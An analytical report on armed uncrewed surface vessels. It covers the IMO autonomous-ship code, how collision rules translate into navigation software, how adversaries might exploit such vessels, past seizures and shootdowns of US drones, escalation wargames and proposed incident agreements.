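The IMO adopted its code at a meeting held from 13 to 22 May 2026. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Governments will now collect experience with it. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

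IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship at all times, however much of the work software does. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Command may pass between masters during a voyage, but only one may hold it at a time, and the incoming master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. Software may not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

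During the voyage the navigation system may choose and carry out manoeuvres by itself if it follows COLREGS. Operators must be able to override it immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it. If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a "fallback state", a safe condition that its designers chose beforehand. The ship should keep records of automated decisions for at least 30 days. Being autonomous gives a cargo ship no privileges over conventional ships, such as the right of way.

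In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in a late draft of the code. The draft defines autonomous systems as ones that act without human intervention but also requires human oversight, so Friedman doubts that any function could be completely autonomous. The two requirements can coexist if the master is on the loop, supervising the system with the power to override it. That power is of little use when the turn takes less time than the master needs to understand it.

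The IMO code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and any other ship that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. A naval USV would therefore be excluded even if it did not qualify as a warship. Seahawk is probably also too small for the code, although the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable.

A navy could still borrow its rule that one named person is responsible at any moment and that anyone taking over must first have time to understand the situation. This would suit a USV that several ships control in turn. The independent override is harder to copy because an adversary can jam the link that carries it.

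Britain is working on its own rules for uncrewed surface vessels. In September 2026 a Conservative MP, Ben Obese-Jecty, asked what progress the Ministry of Defence had made since July on regulating and classifying them. The minister, Luke Pollard, replied that work continued with the Defence Maritime Regulator, the ministry's safety regulator for shipping (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). He added that the Royal Navy operates all its autonomous vessels under Defence Maritime Regulations, the ministry's framework for health, safety and the environment. He gave no completion date and did not explain how the framework treats a remote look-out.

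### A crossing at 20 knots

Suppose the armed USV from the invented case is heading north at 20 knots. Another vessel is 4 nautical miles away, 45 degrees to starboard of the USV's bow, and is heading west at 20 knots. Each is about 2.8 nautical miles from the point where their courses cross, so they will arrive there together in about 8.5 minutes. The USV's radar would show the other vessel's bearing staying the same while its distance shrinks, which is the classic warning sign of a collision.

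The USV must give way because the other vessel is on its starboard side. It should turn right and pass behind the other vessel, which keeps its course and speed. If the other vessel had come from the left, the roles would be reversed.

The gap closes at about 28 knots, or nearly half a nautical mile a minute. The table shows how far apart the vessels would pass if the USV turned right at different distances and the other vessel held its course. The calculation leaves out the time the USV needs to turn, so the real passing distances would be smaller.

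| Distance when the USV turns | Time left before collision | Closest distance after a 35-degree turn | Closest distance after a 60-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nautical miles | 8 min 29 s | 1.2 nautical miles | 2.0 nautical miles |
| 2 nautical miles | 4 min 15 s | 0.6 nautical miles | 1.0 nautical mile |
| 1 nautical mile | 2 min 7 s | 0.3 nautical miles | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Half a nautical mile | 64 s | 0.15 nautical miles | 0.25 nautical miles |

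At 4 nautical miles an operator has time to help. Spending two minutes looking through the camera, calling the other vessel by radio and choosing a turn would reduce the passing distance after a 35-degree turn from 1.2 to about 0.9 nautical miles, which is a small loss. At half a mile the operator would have to notice the alarm, understand the situation and send a command within 64 seconds. The USV would also need time to turn within those 64 seconds, and most of the margin would be gone before its rudder moved.

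The navy could therefore let the operator choose the manoeuvre until the vessels are a set distance apart, perhaps 2 nautical miles in this encounter, and then have the software turn the USV without the operator's approval. An unnecessary turn would do little harm, because the USV can return to its course a few minutes later.

Other manoeuvres can wait for the operator's answer as long as the USV is safe without them. One is turning back towards the warships after the other vessel has passed, because this brings the USV closer to foreign forces. Another is speeding up to cross ahead of the other vessel, because under Rule 15 the give-way vessel must avoid crossing ahead if it can. If the operator does not answer, the USV should do neither.

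When the USV is the stand-on vessel, it should hold its course at first, which gives an operator some minutes to find out whether the other crew has seen it. Once the other vessel is evidently failing to give way, IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* allows the USV to "take action to avoid collision by her manoeuvre alone", and later requires it to act. The software needs authority to do so without an answer from the operator. It also needs a rule against turning left, because that would normally take the USV towards a vessel approaching from its left.

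### Turning the rules into software

Collision-avoidance software typically works in a repeating cycle. It estimates each nearby vessel's position, course and speed, then calculates how close that vessel will come and when. If the distance is too small, the software uses the angles between the two vessels to classify the encounter as overtaking, head-on or crossing. It then works out which vessel gives way and chooses a course and speed.

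COLREGS leave most of the distances to the mariner, and a captain normally puts them in standing orders. In a USV, someone has to enter numbers for how near another vessel may come, when to start giving way, and how long to stand on before doubting that the other crew will give way. Software can calculate the last moment for action more directly by testing every course and speed available to the USV, assuming the other vessel keeps its own course and speed. It can then treat the encounter as an emergency before the last safe option disappears.

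COLREGS are easiest to apply when two vessels meet in open water. With a third vessel, or in a narrow channel, several rules can apply at once, and COLREGS give no complete order of priority. In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues describe how a deep-draught tanker in a channel may have to hold its course for one vessel, give way to another and keep clear of a third that it is overtaking. They compiled an order of priority from the text of the regulations, court rulings and seamanship manuals. Immediate danger comes first, followed by special status such as fishing, then visibility, then channels and traffic lanes, and finally the ordinary rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters.

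They wrote these priorities as logical statements that a computer can work through one at a time. The program records each rule it applied and each rule it set aside, so an investigator can later see why the vessel turned. One of the program's exceptions comes from a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling on a collision outside a dredged channel near Dubai. The court decided that the crossing rule still applies to a ship waiting to enter a channel until the ship is on its final approach, which a programmer could easily have got wrong from the text of COLREGS alone.

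Verma and colleagues report that the method reproduced experts' decisions in three worked scenarios. These scenarios tested reasoning on paper, and the program received the facts as input. At sea, a USV must recognise that the boat ahead is fishing, perhaps through a wet camera lens, before it can apply the rules about fishing boats.

### How good is "compliant"?

Manufacturers and researchers often describe their software as COLREGS-compliant. *Quantifying protocol evaluation for autonomous collision avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) found that most published tests did not define the term in a measurable way. One system it reviewed correctly avoided turning left in head-on encounters, but did not seem to favor turns large enough for the other crew to notice. Courts have treated about 35 degrees as the minimum for an apparent turn, and have held ships that turned less partly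 to blame for collisions.

Woerner and colleagues proposed scoring each encounter from 0 to 100%, with separate scores for safety and for compliance with the rules. The safety score depends on how close the vessels came and how they were pointing at that moment. The compliance score depends on whether each vessel did what its role required. Separate scores are useful because a USV can pass at a safe distance after a series of small turns that left the other crew unsure what it would do, or follow every rule and still pass too close. But whoever sets up the test chooses the penalties and the pass mark, so a navy that accepts a score of 90% from a contractor should ask who chose them.

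In trials at sea, the choice of software affected both how closely a USV passed other vessels and how much longer its route became. Silva de Lima, Bisinotto and Tannuri (2025), in *Toward Safe Autonomy at Sea*, tested three methods on a small USV in Guanabara Bay, Brazil. The behaviour-based method, which weighs several goals such as reaching the destination and keeping clear, passed other vessels at 30 metres on average and lengthened the route by 27%. A path-planning method kept the same distance but lengthened the route by 47%. The third method, which rules out any velocity that would lead to a collision, did worse than the behaviour-based method on both measures, passing at 13 metres and lengthening the route by 38%.

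All three methods are described as following the same rules, yet with one of them the USV passed less than half as far from other vessels as it did with the other two. The trials also provide little evidence about encounters at 20 knots, because even with the best method the USV covered an average of 179 metres in 175 seconds, or about 2 knots. At 20 knots a vessel covers 13 metres in 1.3 seconds.

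Tests at higher speed have gone less well. Jeans (2026), in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, reports that the US Navy's GARC, a drone speedboat about 5 metres long, collided with another boat at speed during a military test. Reuters had described a collision off California in July 2025 in which one drone boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Avoiding a stopped boat is among the simplest problems in navigation, so the accident suggests that the weak point may be the detection, communications or control systems needed to follow the rules as much as the rules themselves. Jeans also reports that another GARC stopped working during a failed test in the Middle East in early 2026.

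The same boats had by then logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol during the war with Iran, according to the Pentagon, an average of about 5 knots. Distance is a poor measure of skill at avoiding collisions, because a vessel can cross much of an ocean without meeting another. The same is true of the 2,000 nautical miles that Sea Hunter's maker advertises. More useful figures, which navies rarely publish, would be the number of close encounters, how many of them involved vessels that broke the rules, and how often a person had to take over.

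### Exploiting a vessel that always gives way

An opponent who knows that a USV will always give way can steer it without touching it. Suppose the USV is following the warships at 20 knots and a speedboat approaches from starboard on a collision course. The USV turns 60 degrees to the right for four minutes, then angles back to its old track for another four, which leaves it about 1.3 nautical miles further behind the warships. If it can go 5 knots faster than they do, it needs another 16 minutes to catch up. Two speedboats taking turns could begin the next approach well before then.

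The direction of the turns is also predictable. A USV that turns right each time could end up in shallow water, outside the range of its relay aircraft, or inside the opponent's territorial sea, where it loses much of its freedom to operate.

An opponent could also exploit Rule 18. A USV under power must keep clear of boats fishing with nets or lines that limit their movement, so a row of fishing boats could close a strait to it. Some of those boats may work for a state, and a camera that detects the fishing signal on a mast cannot show whether there is a net in the water. A warship can also legitimately claim priority while launching or recovering aircraft, because it then counts as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. A frigate could keep the USV away for as long as its helicopter was landing and taking off.

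This tactic is plausible but not well documented. Opponents have obstructed crewed ships in similar ways for decades, and navies have agreed codes of conduct partly in response. But a watch officer would recognise the third identical approach as deliberate and report it, whereas software that treats each encounter as new would keep turning away.

COLREGS already rule out some of these tricks. A boat that comes up from behind remains the overtaking vessel, and must keep clear, even if it later appears on the USV's starboard side. Software that reclassified the encounter every second would wrongly give way to that boat. A stand-on vessel must also hold its course, so a speedboat that keeps swerving back towards the USV is breaking the rules. The USV should still avoid it, but the recorded tracks would give the navy good evidence for a protest.

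The navy can also make the USV harder to force off course while still following the rules. The software could count approaches by the same boats and alert an operator after the second one. The operator could then call the boats, send for a crewed ship or decide to stop following the warships. Instead of always turning right, the USV could slow down and let a boat pass ahead, as long as it slows early enough for the boat's crew to notice.

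### The cost of not giving way

The remaining option is to hold course and expect the other vessel to move. In theory, an uncrewed vessel is well suited to this. If two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who controls his car remotely has less to fear than one sitting inside. An opponent who believed the USV would never turn would have to keep his own boats out of its way.

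A USV with orders to hold its course until the other side gives way is in effect threatening to ram, which COLREGS do not permit. Rule 2 allows a vessel to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and losing sight of some warships is not an immediate danger. The threat also works only if the navy is prepared to ram a boat with people in it, and that boat might be a real fishing vessel whose crew knows nothing about the contest.

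A collision would also be expensive to defend in court. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, American law lets people claim damages for harm caused by a public vessel, and a ship without a proper look-out will probably share the blame unless its owner can prove that the lack of one did not contribute to the collision. Whether a USV has a proper look-out is already disputed, and an order to ignore the crossing rule would make its legal position much worse. The adversary's citizens might not be able to use this law, because foreigners can sue under it only if their governments allow similar claims by Americans. But the USV could just as easily hit a Filipino trawler or a Greek tanker, whose owners might be able to sue.

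The political damage may be greater. China and Iran both cited danger to navigation when they seized American uncrewed craft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. If the US Navy programmed its vessels to ignore COLREGS, that excuse would become partly true, and American complaints about reckless foreign captains would be less persuasive.

Neither the software nor the console operator should therefore have the authority to hold the USV's course and speed when it ought to give way. If a navy wants to keep that option, the decision belongs with an officer senior enough to authorise warning shots, because the other crew will take a refusal to give way as a threat of force. Even then, the USV should keep its emergency manoeuvre, so that it turns or stops in the last seconds if the other boat does not.

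## What happens when an adversary obstructs, seizes or destroys an unmanned system?

A foreign warship can seize a USV even if it obeys every collision rule. Between 2016 and 2023, China, Iran and Russia seized, shot down or struck American uncrewed systems in four well-documented incidents, none of which killed anyone. Three ended with protests or the return of the craft, but in the other the American president prepared air strikes before calling them off. Some analysts conclude that crises stay smaller when states lose only machines. Others expect the use of machines to lead both sides to take more risks and launch more attacks. The evidence partly supports both claims, but nearly all of it comes from systems that people were flying or supervising.

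### Two seizures at sea

In December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was recovering two ocean gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A glider is a small UUV that moves slowly forward by sinking and rising, measuring the water as it goes. Cronk reported in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a boat and picked up one of the gliders before the Bowditch could. The glider had just completed a pre-programmed survey route, according to the Pentagon (2016), so nobody was steering it.

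An American official told Stewart, a Reuters reporter, that the glider was "clearly marked in English not to be removed from the water". The boat's crew either could not read the label or ignored it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect passing ships, which is hard to accept because the survey ship Bowditch was there to collect it. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for it back, without success. The United States then protested through diplomatic channels, and on 19 December, four days after the seizure, the Chinese ship returned the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin. It is still unclear whether the Chinese captain acted on orders.

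Iran tried to seize a Saildrone Explorer, a small unmanned surface vessel with a rigid sail, solar panels and cameras, in 2022. Binnie (2022) reported that a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards took it in tow in the Gulf on the night of 29 August. The patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter went after it, and the Iranians let the drone go.

On 1 September the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more U.S. Saildrones out of the Red Sea. The U.S. Navy (2022) said the drones were unarmed and taking unclassified photographs at least 4 nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane. According to Janes, Iranian media said the frigate had repeatedly found them inside shipping lanes. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Seizes and Later Releases Two U.S. Navy Unmanned Surface Vessels* reports Iran's claim that the Americans ignored repeated warnings to change the drones' direction. Position records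 could show where the drones were, but it is harder to establish whether anyone received the warnings, because a Saildrone has nobody aboard to answer a radio call.

Two American destroyers nearby each launched a helicopter. The ships stayed with the frigate and talked to its crew until the Iranians released the drones at 8 a.m. the next day, 18 hours after taking them, according to DVIDS (2022), the US military's media service. gCaptain's *U.S. Compels Iran To Again Release Seized U.S. Sail Drones* describes Iranian television footage of more than a dozen sailors pushing the drones off the deck. The American statements mention no decision above the Fifth Fleet, the US naval command for the region. That suggests the regional commander handled the response, although a public statement might not mention a call to Washington.

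Both rescues in 2022 depended on crewed ships being close by. Tringham's *US Fifth Fleet USV transits Strait of Hormuz for first time* reports that two Coast Guard cutters escorted a 13-metre American USV on the fleet's first uncrewed transit of the strait in April 2023. An escort makes seizure much harder, but it also puts crews back in the waters that the USV was supposed to keep them out of.

In the invented case, the controlling ship would need almost seven hours to reach the armed USV if the warships tried to board it. A container of missiles would be much more valuable to capture than a Saildrone's camera. The navy could sink the USV to prevent the missiles' capture, but doing so with a boarding party on deck would kill people, so it should need the same approval as a lethal strike. Without that approval, the commander would have to sink the USV before anyone climbs aboard. Superiors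 should therefore decide before the mission whether the commander may do this, and how close a boat may come first.

### Two aircraft lost

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile shot down an RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that the US Navy was flying near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command said the drone was in international airspace (RFE/RL), but Iranian media said it was in Iranian airspace (Shahla, Fattah and Talev, 2019). Tension was already high because the United States had tightened its sanctions in May and six oil tankers had been attacked in the area within two months (Drone Wars UK, *Global Hawk Down*, 2019).

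President Trump said he came within ten minutes of launching retaliatory strikes but called them off after hearing that about 150 people would probably die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. It is unclear how far the operation had gone. KETR's *Trump Says He Called Off Strike On Iran*, an NPR report, describes a strike that he had ordered and then cancelled. In a television interview quoted by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), he said the deaths would have come "after I said go ahead", as if he had not yet given the final order. Anonymous officials disagreed about whether the strike aircraft had taken off.

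The president clearly made the decision himself. If his account is right, he considered the expected deaths only minutes before the attack, although planners could have given him an estimate at the start. He also said he found it hard to believe that the Iranians had shot down the drone intentionally, which let both governments treat the shootdown as one officer's mistake. The United States still retaliated with a cyberattack. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) counts this as a restrained response to the loss of a $130 million aircraft.

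The collision over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 was closer to an accident. Two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an MQ-9, a remotely piloted American drone, on a surveillance flight in international airspace, and one of them hit its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). General James Hecker, the US Air Force's commander in Europe, said the fighters had earlier dumped fuel on the drone and flown in front of it several times, according to Vergun's *Russian Fighter Strikes U.S. Unmanned Aircraft*. He called this reckless and said the incident demonstrated "a lack of competence", which implies he did not think the pilot meant to hit the drone. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control during a sharp manoeuvre.

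In 2023 a Russian fighter jet hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and damaged it so badly that its operators decided to bring it down in the water. Russian jets had often harassed MQ-9s in the region before, according to Breaking Defense (2023). WHYY's *U.S.: Russian fighter jet hits American drone over Black Sea* (2023) reported that President Biden's national security adviser briefed him on the collision, but the visible response was diplomatic. Two days later the Americans released declassified video from the drone, and U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) summarises the footage. A government that loses an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to describe what happened, so a recording sent back before the crash may be its best evidence.

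Later that month American officials told reporters that surveillance drones were now flying further south over the Black Sea, away from Crimea. If so, the harassment pushed the drones back, even though the crisis stayed small.

### Russian drones over NATO territory

Such encounters became more common in 2025. MIT's school of humanities and social sciences reports in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory that year and that NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

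The contrast suggests that governments shoot at machines more readily than at pilots. The comparison is imperfect, because a drone may be carrying explosives towards a target and cannot answer a warning, while a fighter pilot can see the interceptor alongside and turn away. Russia did not attack NATO over these losses, but it was already fighting a large war in Ukraine and had strong reasons not to start another.

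The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is an even weaker test. States already exchanging missiles do not need a lost drone as a reason to escalate, and the effect of losing one is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in the war.

### Fewer reprisals, more attacks

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, calls his explanation "remote-controlled restraint". Leaders feel less anger over losing a machine than over losing a crew, and they see less need to destroy the weapon responsible. They can also keep the loss quiet, since no one has been captured or killed. He compares two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

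The opposing argument is that a state will send an unmanned system where it would not send a crew, and that an adversary will be more willing to attack a system with no one aboard. After the 2019 incident, an Iranian commander claimed that his forces could also have shot down an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard but chose not to. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) argues that by shooting at a drone, an attacker may signal its opposition, impress people at home and learn about the other side's capabilities, with less risk than if it attacked a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's later book warns of "moral hazard", meaning that leaders who expect to lose little in a confrontation may start more of them.

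Both claims can be true, because one is about how often an incident leads to retaliation and the other is about how many incidents there are. To use invented figures, suppose that half of all attacks on crewed aircraft led to air strikes, compared with one in ten attacks on drones. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones would reduce the number of air strikes if drones were attacked twice as often, but increase it if they were attacked six times as often. Wargames give a rough idea of how people respond to a single loss, but the number of attacks is harder to estimate because governments do not announce every time another state harasses or destroys one of their drones.

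### What the wargames found

Lin-Greenberg ran his wargames in autumn 2017 with 28 people who had military experience. He assigned them at random to seven teams, each of which played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

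None of the four drone teams recommended air strikes, while all three of the other teams did. Two of those three also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, higher alert levels and a show of force.

Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, a random draw would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. But seven teams are too few to estimate how large the effect would be among other people or in other crises, and Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical conclusions from them.

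Participants in the drone teams joked about the loss, and one group agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite another attack. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets. These measures might deter Katunia, but they would make a second incident more dangerous than the first, because the United States would have to carry out a strike it had just rejected or back down publicly, and the escorts' pilots would be within range of the same missiles.

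In the wargames, every loss of a crewed aircraft involved four deaths, so their results could not separate the effect of losing the aircraft from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American military officers. Some read that a drone had been shot down, and others that a crewed aircraft had been shot down and its pilot killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

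There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to a real crisis:

- The participants were American military personnel, who advise on such decisions but do not usually make the final one.
- Nobody played Katunia, so the games measured the first response to an attack but not what the other side would have done next.
- The Predator was old and cost about $4 million. One participant joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire it.

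The Predator's low value matters most when applying these results to an armed USV. A member of one drone team said the team could have sent special forces or carried out a strike if it had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft. Losing a vessel with modern missiles and secret codes might therefore provoke a response closer to the one the teams chose for a crewed aircraft.

Real leaders have also behaved less predictably than the teams. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people aboard. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not order a strike. Fifty years later, by his own account, President Trump came within minutes of a strike over the loss of a drone. Presidents also have to consider other wars, allies and the next election, which may matter more than whether anyone was aboard.

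Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame that supports the opposing claim. Players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. He accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. An adversary that has destroyed several drones without consequences may therefore wrongly expect no retaliation for destroying another.

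### RAND's game with autonomous forces

The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems, and reported on it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Unlike Lin-Greenberg's teams, the players faced opponents who reacted to them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, published a detailed account of the game.

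In the wargame, China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China then used submarines to sink an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and later shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting the submarines.

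Nobody had died by this point, and the Chinese side may have thought it was still taking only small risks. But Japan and the United States decided that its behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

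RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives at least as much support to another explanation. Japan and the United States took the decisive step when they chose to sink the submarine after losing several machines. The two sides seem to have valued those machines differently, which could happen just as easily with remotely piloted ones.

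RAND also considered escalation least likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can pause and losing a machine is less serious than losing a person. It considered escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. Although the first arrangement was safer, it left the initiative to China.

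This is a useful way to think about the problem, but one game is weak evidence for it. The sides differed in their aims as well as their use of machines, so the Chinese players might have escalated anyway. To isolate the effect of autonomy, RAND would need to repeat the scenario many times and change only whether humans or machines made the decisions.

RAND's players also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to signal resolve. This seems unlikely to work at sea, because a warship's crew who see a gun turn towards them cannot tell whether an operator has switched it to automatic. The other government would have to announce the change, and the announcement could be a bluff.

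### Remotely piloted and autonomous systems

A pilot flew the MQ-9 from a console. The Global Hawk flew largely by itself along a planned route while a pilot supervised from the ground. The glider and the Saildrones steered themselves along routes or within areas that people had set. None of them could choose and attack a target on its own. The four incidents therefore provide some evidence about what happens when a state loses a machine that navigates by itself, but none about losing one that decides to use force.

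The missing evidence matters because Lin-Greenberg's argument is about a state that has lost only a machine. If the armed USV fired on a boarding party and killed sailors, its owner might have lost nothing, but Lin-Greenberg's reasoning implies that the deaths would make the other side more likely to respond violently. The reassuring results apply only while the machine harms no one. This is a further argument against letting a USV use lethal force to defend itself, a question the rules of engagement leave unsettled.

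*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Burgess Laird, RAND, 2020) describes more general dangers between the United States and Russia. A state that expects an attack at machine speed may strike first for fear of losing its forces before it can respond. Fighting could also move faster than leaders can exchange messages. Russian leaders might mistake a swarm's attack on air defences for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, because both depend on some of the same radars and command posts.

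Laird's fourth danger applies most directly to ships that shadow each other. A captain may pull back to show restraint. A person on the other side could recognise this as an offer to de-escalate, whereas a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat it as a chance to advance. Laird offers arguments but no data, and a navy could program a USV never to close the distance when a foreign ship withdraws. But the programmers would have to anticipate each such signal, and captains sometimes invent new ones.

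Autonomy also makes it harder to explain an incident as a mistake. After Iran shot down a US drone in 2019, Trump could suggest that an Iranian officer had acted wrongly, and that kind of explanation lets a government back down without appearing weak. The owner of an autonomous vessel could blame a software fault, but the other side would have little reason to believe it unless the owner disclosed the vessel's records, which could reveal how it detects and selects targets.

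### Codes written for crews

Rival navies have made rules for their encounters before. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly collided or nearly did, and their aircraft flew low over each other's ships. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 after negotiations led mainly by their navies. Two more codes followed in the Pacific in 2014.

| Code | Participants and status | Main contents | Difficulty with uncrewed systems |
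|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia; binding | Keep clear of the other side's ships; do not endanger a ship while watching it; do not simulate attacks; review incidents every year | It defines "aircraft" as manned, and a warship partly by its crew |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), 2014 | About 20 navies, including those of the United States, China and Japan; voluntary | Use standard radio procedures and short signals; avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars | Somebody must understand the signals and answer |
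| US–China memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014 | The two defence ministries; voluntary | Communicate early and keep a safe distance; a 2015 annex covers encounters between aircraft | It relies on crews to explain their intentions |

The 1972 agreement tells aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's aircraft, but an MQ-9 is not an "aircraft" under its definition. Russia could therefore argue that the agreement did not protect the drone in the Black Sea incident, although general duties to fly safely would still apply. A USV is more likely to be covered. Even if it is not a warship, it might count as a naval auxiliary, which the agreement defines without mentioning a crew.

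One of the agreement's rules suits the armed USV's mission well. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the other ship. Software can keep a set distance more consistently than a tired watch officer, but the agreement does not specify a distance, and the USV would need one. It would also need a way to recognise when it was "embarrassing" a formation, for example by sitting where the ships were about to turn.

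CUES is easier to adapt because much of it is fixed signals. A USV could transmit a standard phrase for "I am turning to starboard" and recognise the same phrase from another ship. It would have more trouble with an unscripted question in accented English over a bad radio channel. A controller could answer by satellite while the link worked, but the other crew might not realise that the controller was 200 nautical miles away.

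None of the three codes deals properly with seizure. China took the glider two years after CUES and the memorandum came into use, and neither covers what a captain should do with another navy's uncrewed craft. They also leave out many of the boats that harass foreign vessels, since CUES does not bind coast guards or fishing fleets. A safety code also cannot settle a dispute about where ships may go. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea despite the 1972 agreement, because Moscow believed they had no right to be in its territorial waters.

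The regular meetings may be more useful for uncrewed systems than the rules. Naval officers can compare recordings, complain in private and explain a malfunction before politicians turn it into a public dispute. But the meetings depend on political relations. China suspended its maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024.

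### Could rivals agree on rules for autonomous incidents?

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement, in a paper for CNAS (2021). They worried that combat might become too fast for people to control, making it harder to manage escalation or end a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, returns to the idea and argues that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, citing their November 2024 agreement that people should keep control over nuclear weapons.

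The proposal is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore it and a workshop that followed. One participant believed the group spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone had spent on it before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then examined measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. It attributes risks of accidents and miscalculation there to most armed forces' limited experience with these systems.

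Better signals would be the easiest measure to adopt. States could agree that every naval USV must automatically acknowledge a radio call, give a channel for reaching a person, and report whether its link to that person is working. In the Red Sea, such a rule would have made it easier to check Iran's claim that it had warned the operators. A navy might accept the first two requirements but refuse the third, because an adversary could learn from the link report whether its jamming had succeeded. An adversary could also imitate a USV's signals, so the messages would need authentication.

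A flag, a light or a painted symbol could show that a vessel has nobody aboard, and another navy could check for it by looking. The glider was taken despite its label, so a mark may not stop someone who wants to take the craft. A mark might even encourage an attack by assuring a captain that a shot would kill nobody. Large USVs also sometimes carry technicians, so the mark would be wrong unless the navy removed it whenever people went aboard.

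A mark for the degree of autonomy would be much less useful. Other navies could not verify it from outside, and an operator could change the vessel's mode or install new software without changing the mark. A state would also have an incentive to label all its vessels autonomous if it thought this would make opponents more cautious.

Keep-out areas would do the most to reduce dangerous encounters, because software can follow a distance limit reliably. If states agreed that no USV may come within 2 nautical miles of a foreign warship without permission, the warship's crew would have three minutes to call a USV that crossed the limit at 40 knots and prepare their defences before it reached them. A USV could still follow and watch the warship from outside the limit.

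Negotiators would need to decide who must move when a warship heads towards a USV. If the USV always has to retreat, a frigate could chase it out of the area, much as speedboats could exploit the collision rules. A fairer rule would forbid the USV to approach the warship but not require it to flee at full speed. The keep-out limit should also apply around warships rather than places. Otherwise, a state could declare a permanent keep-out area around a disputed reef and claim that everyone who respected it had accepted the state's sovereignty over the reef.

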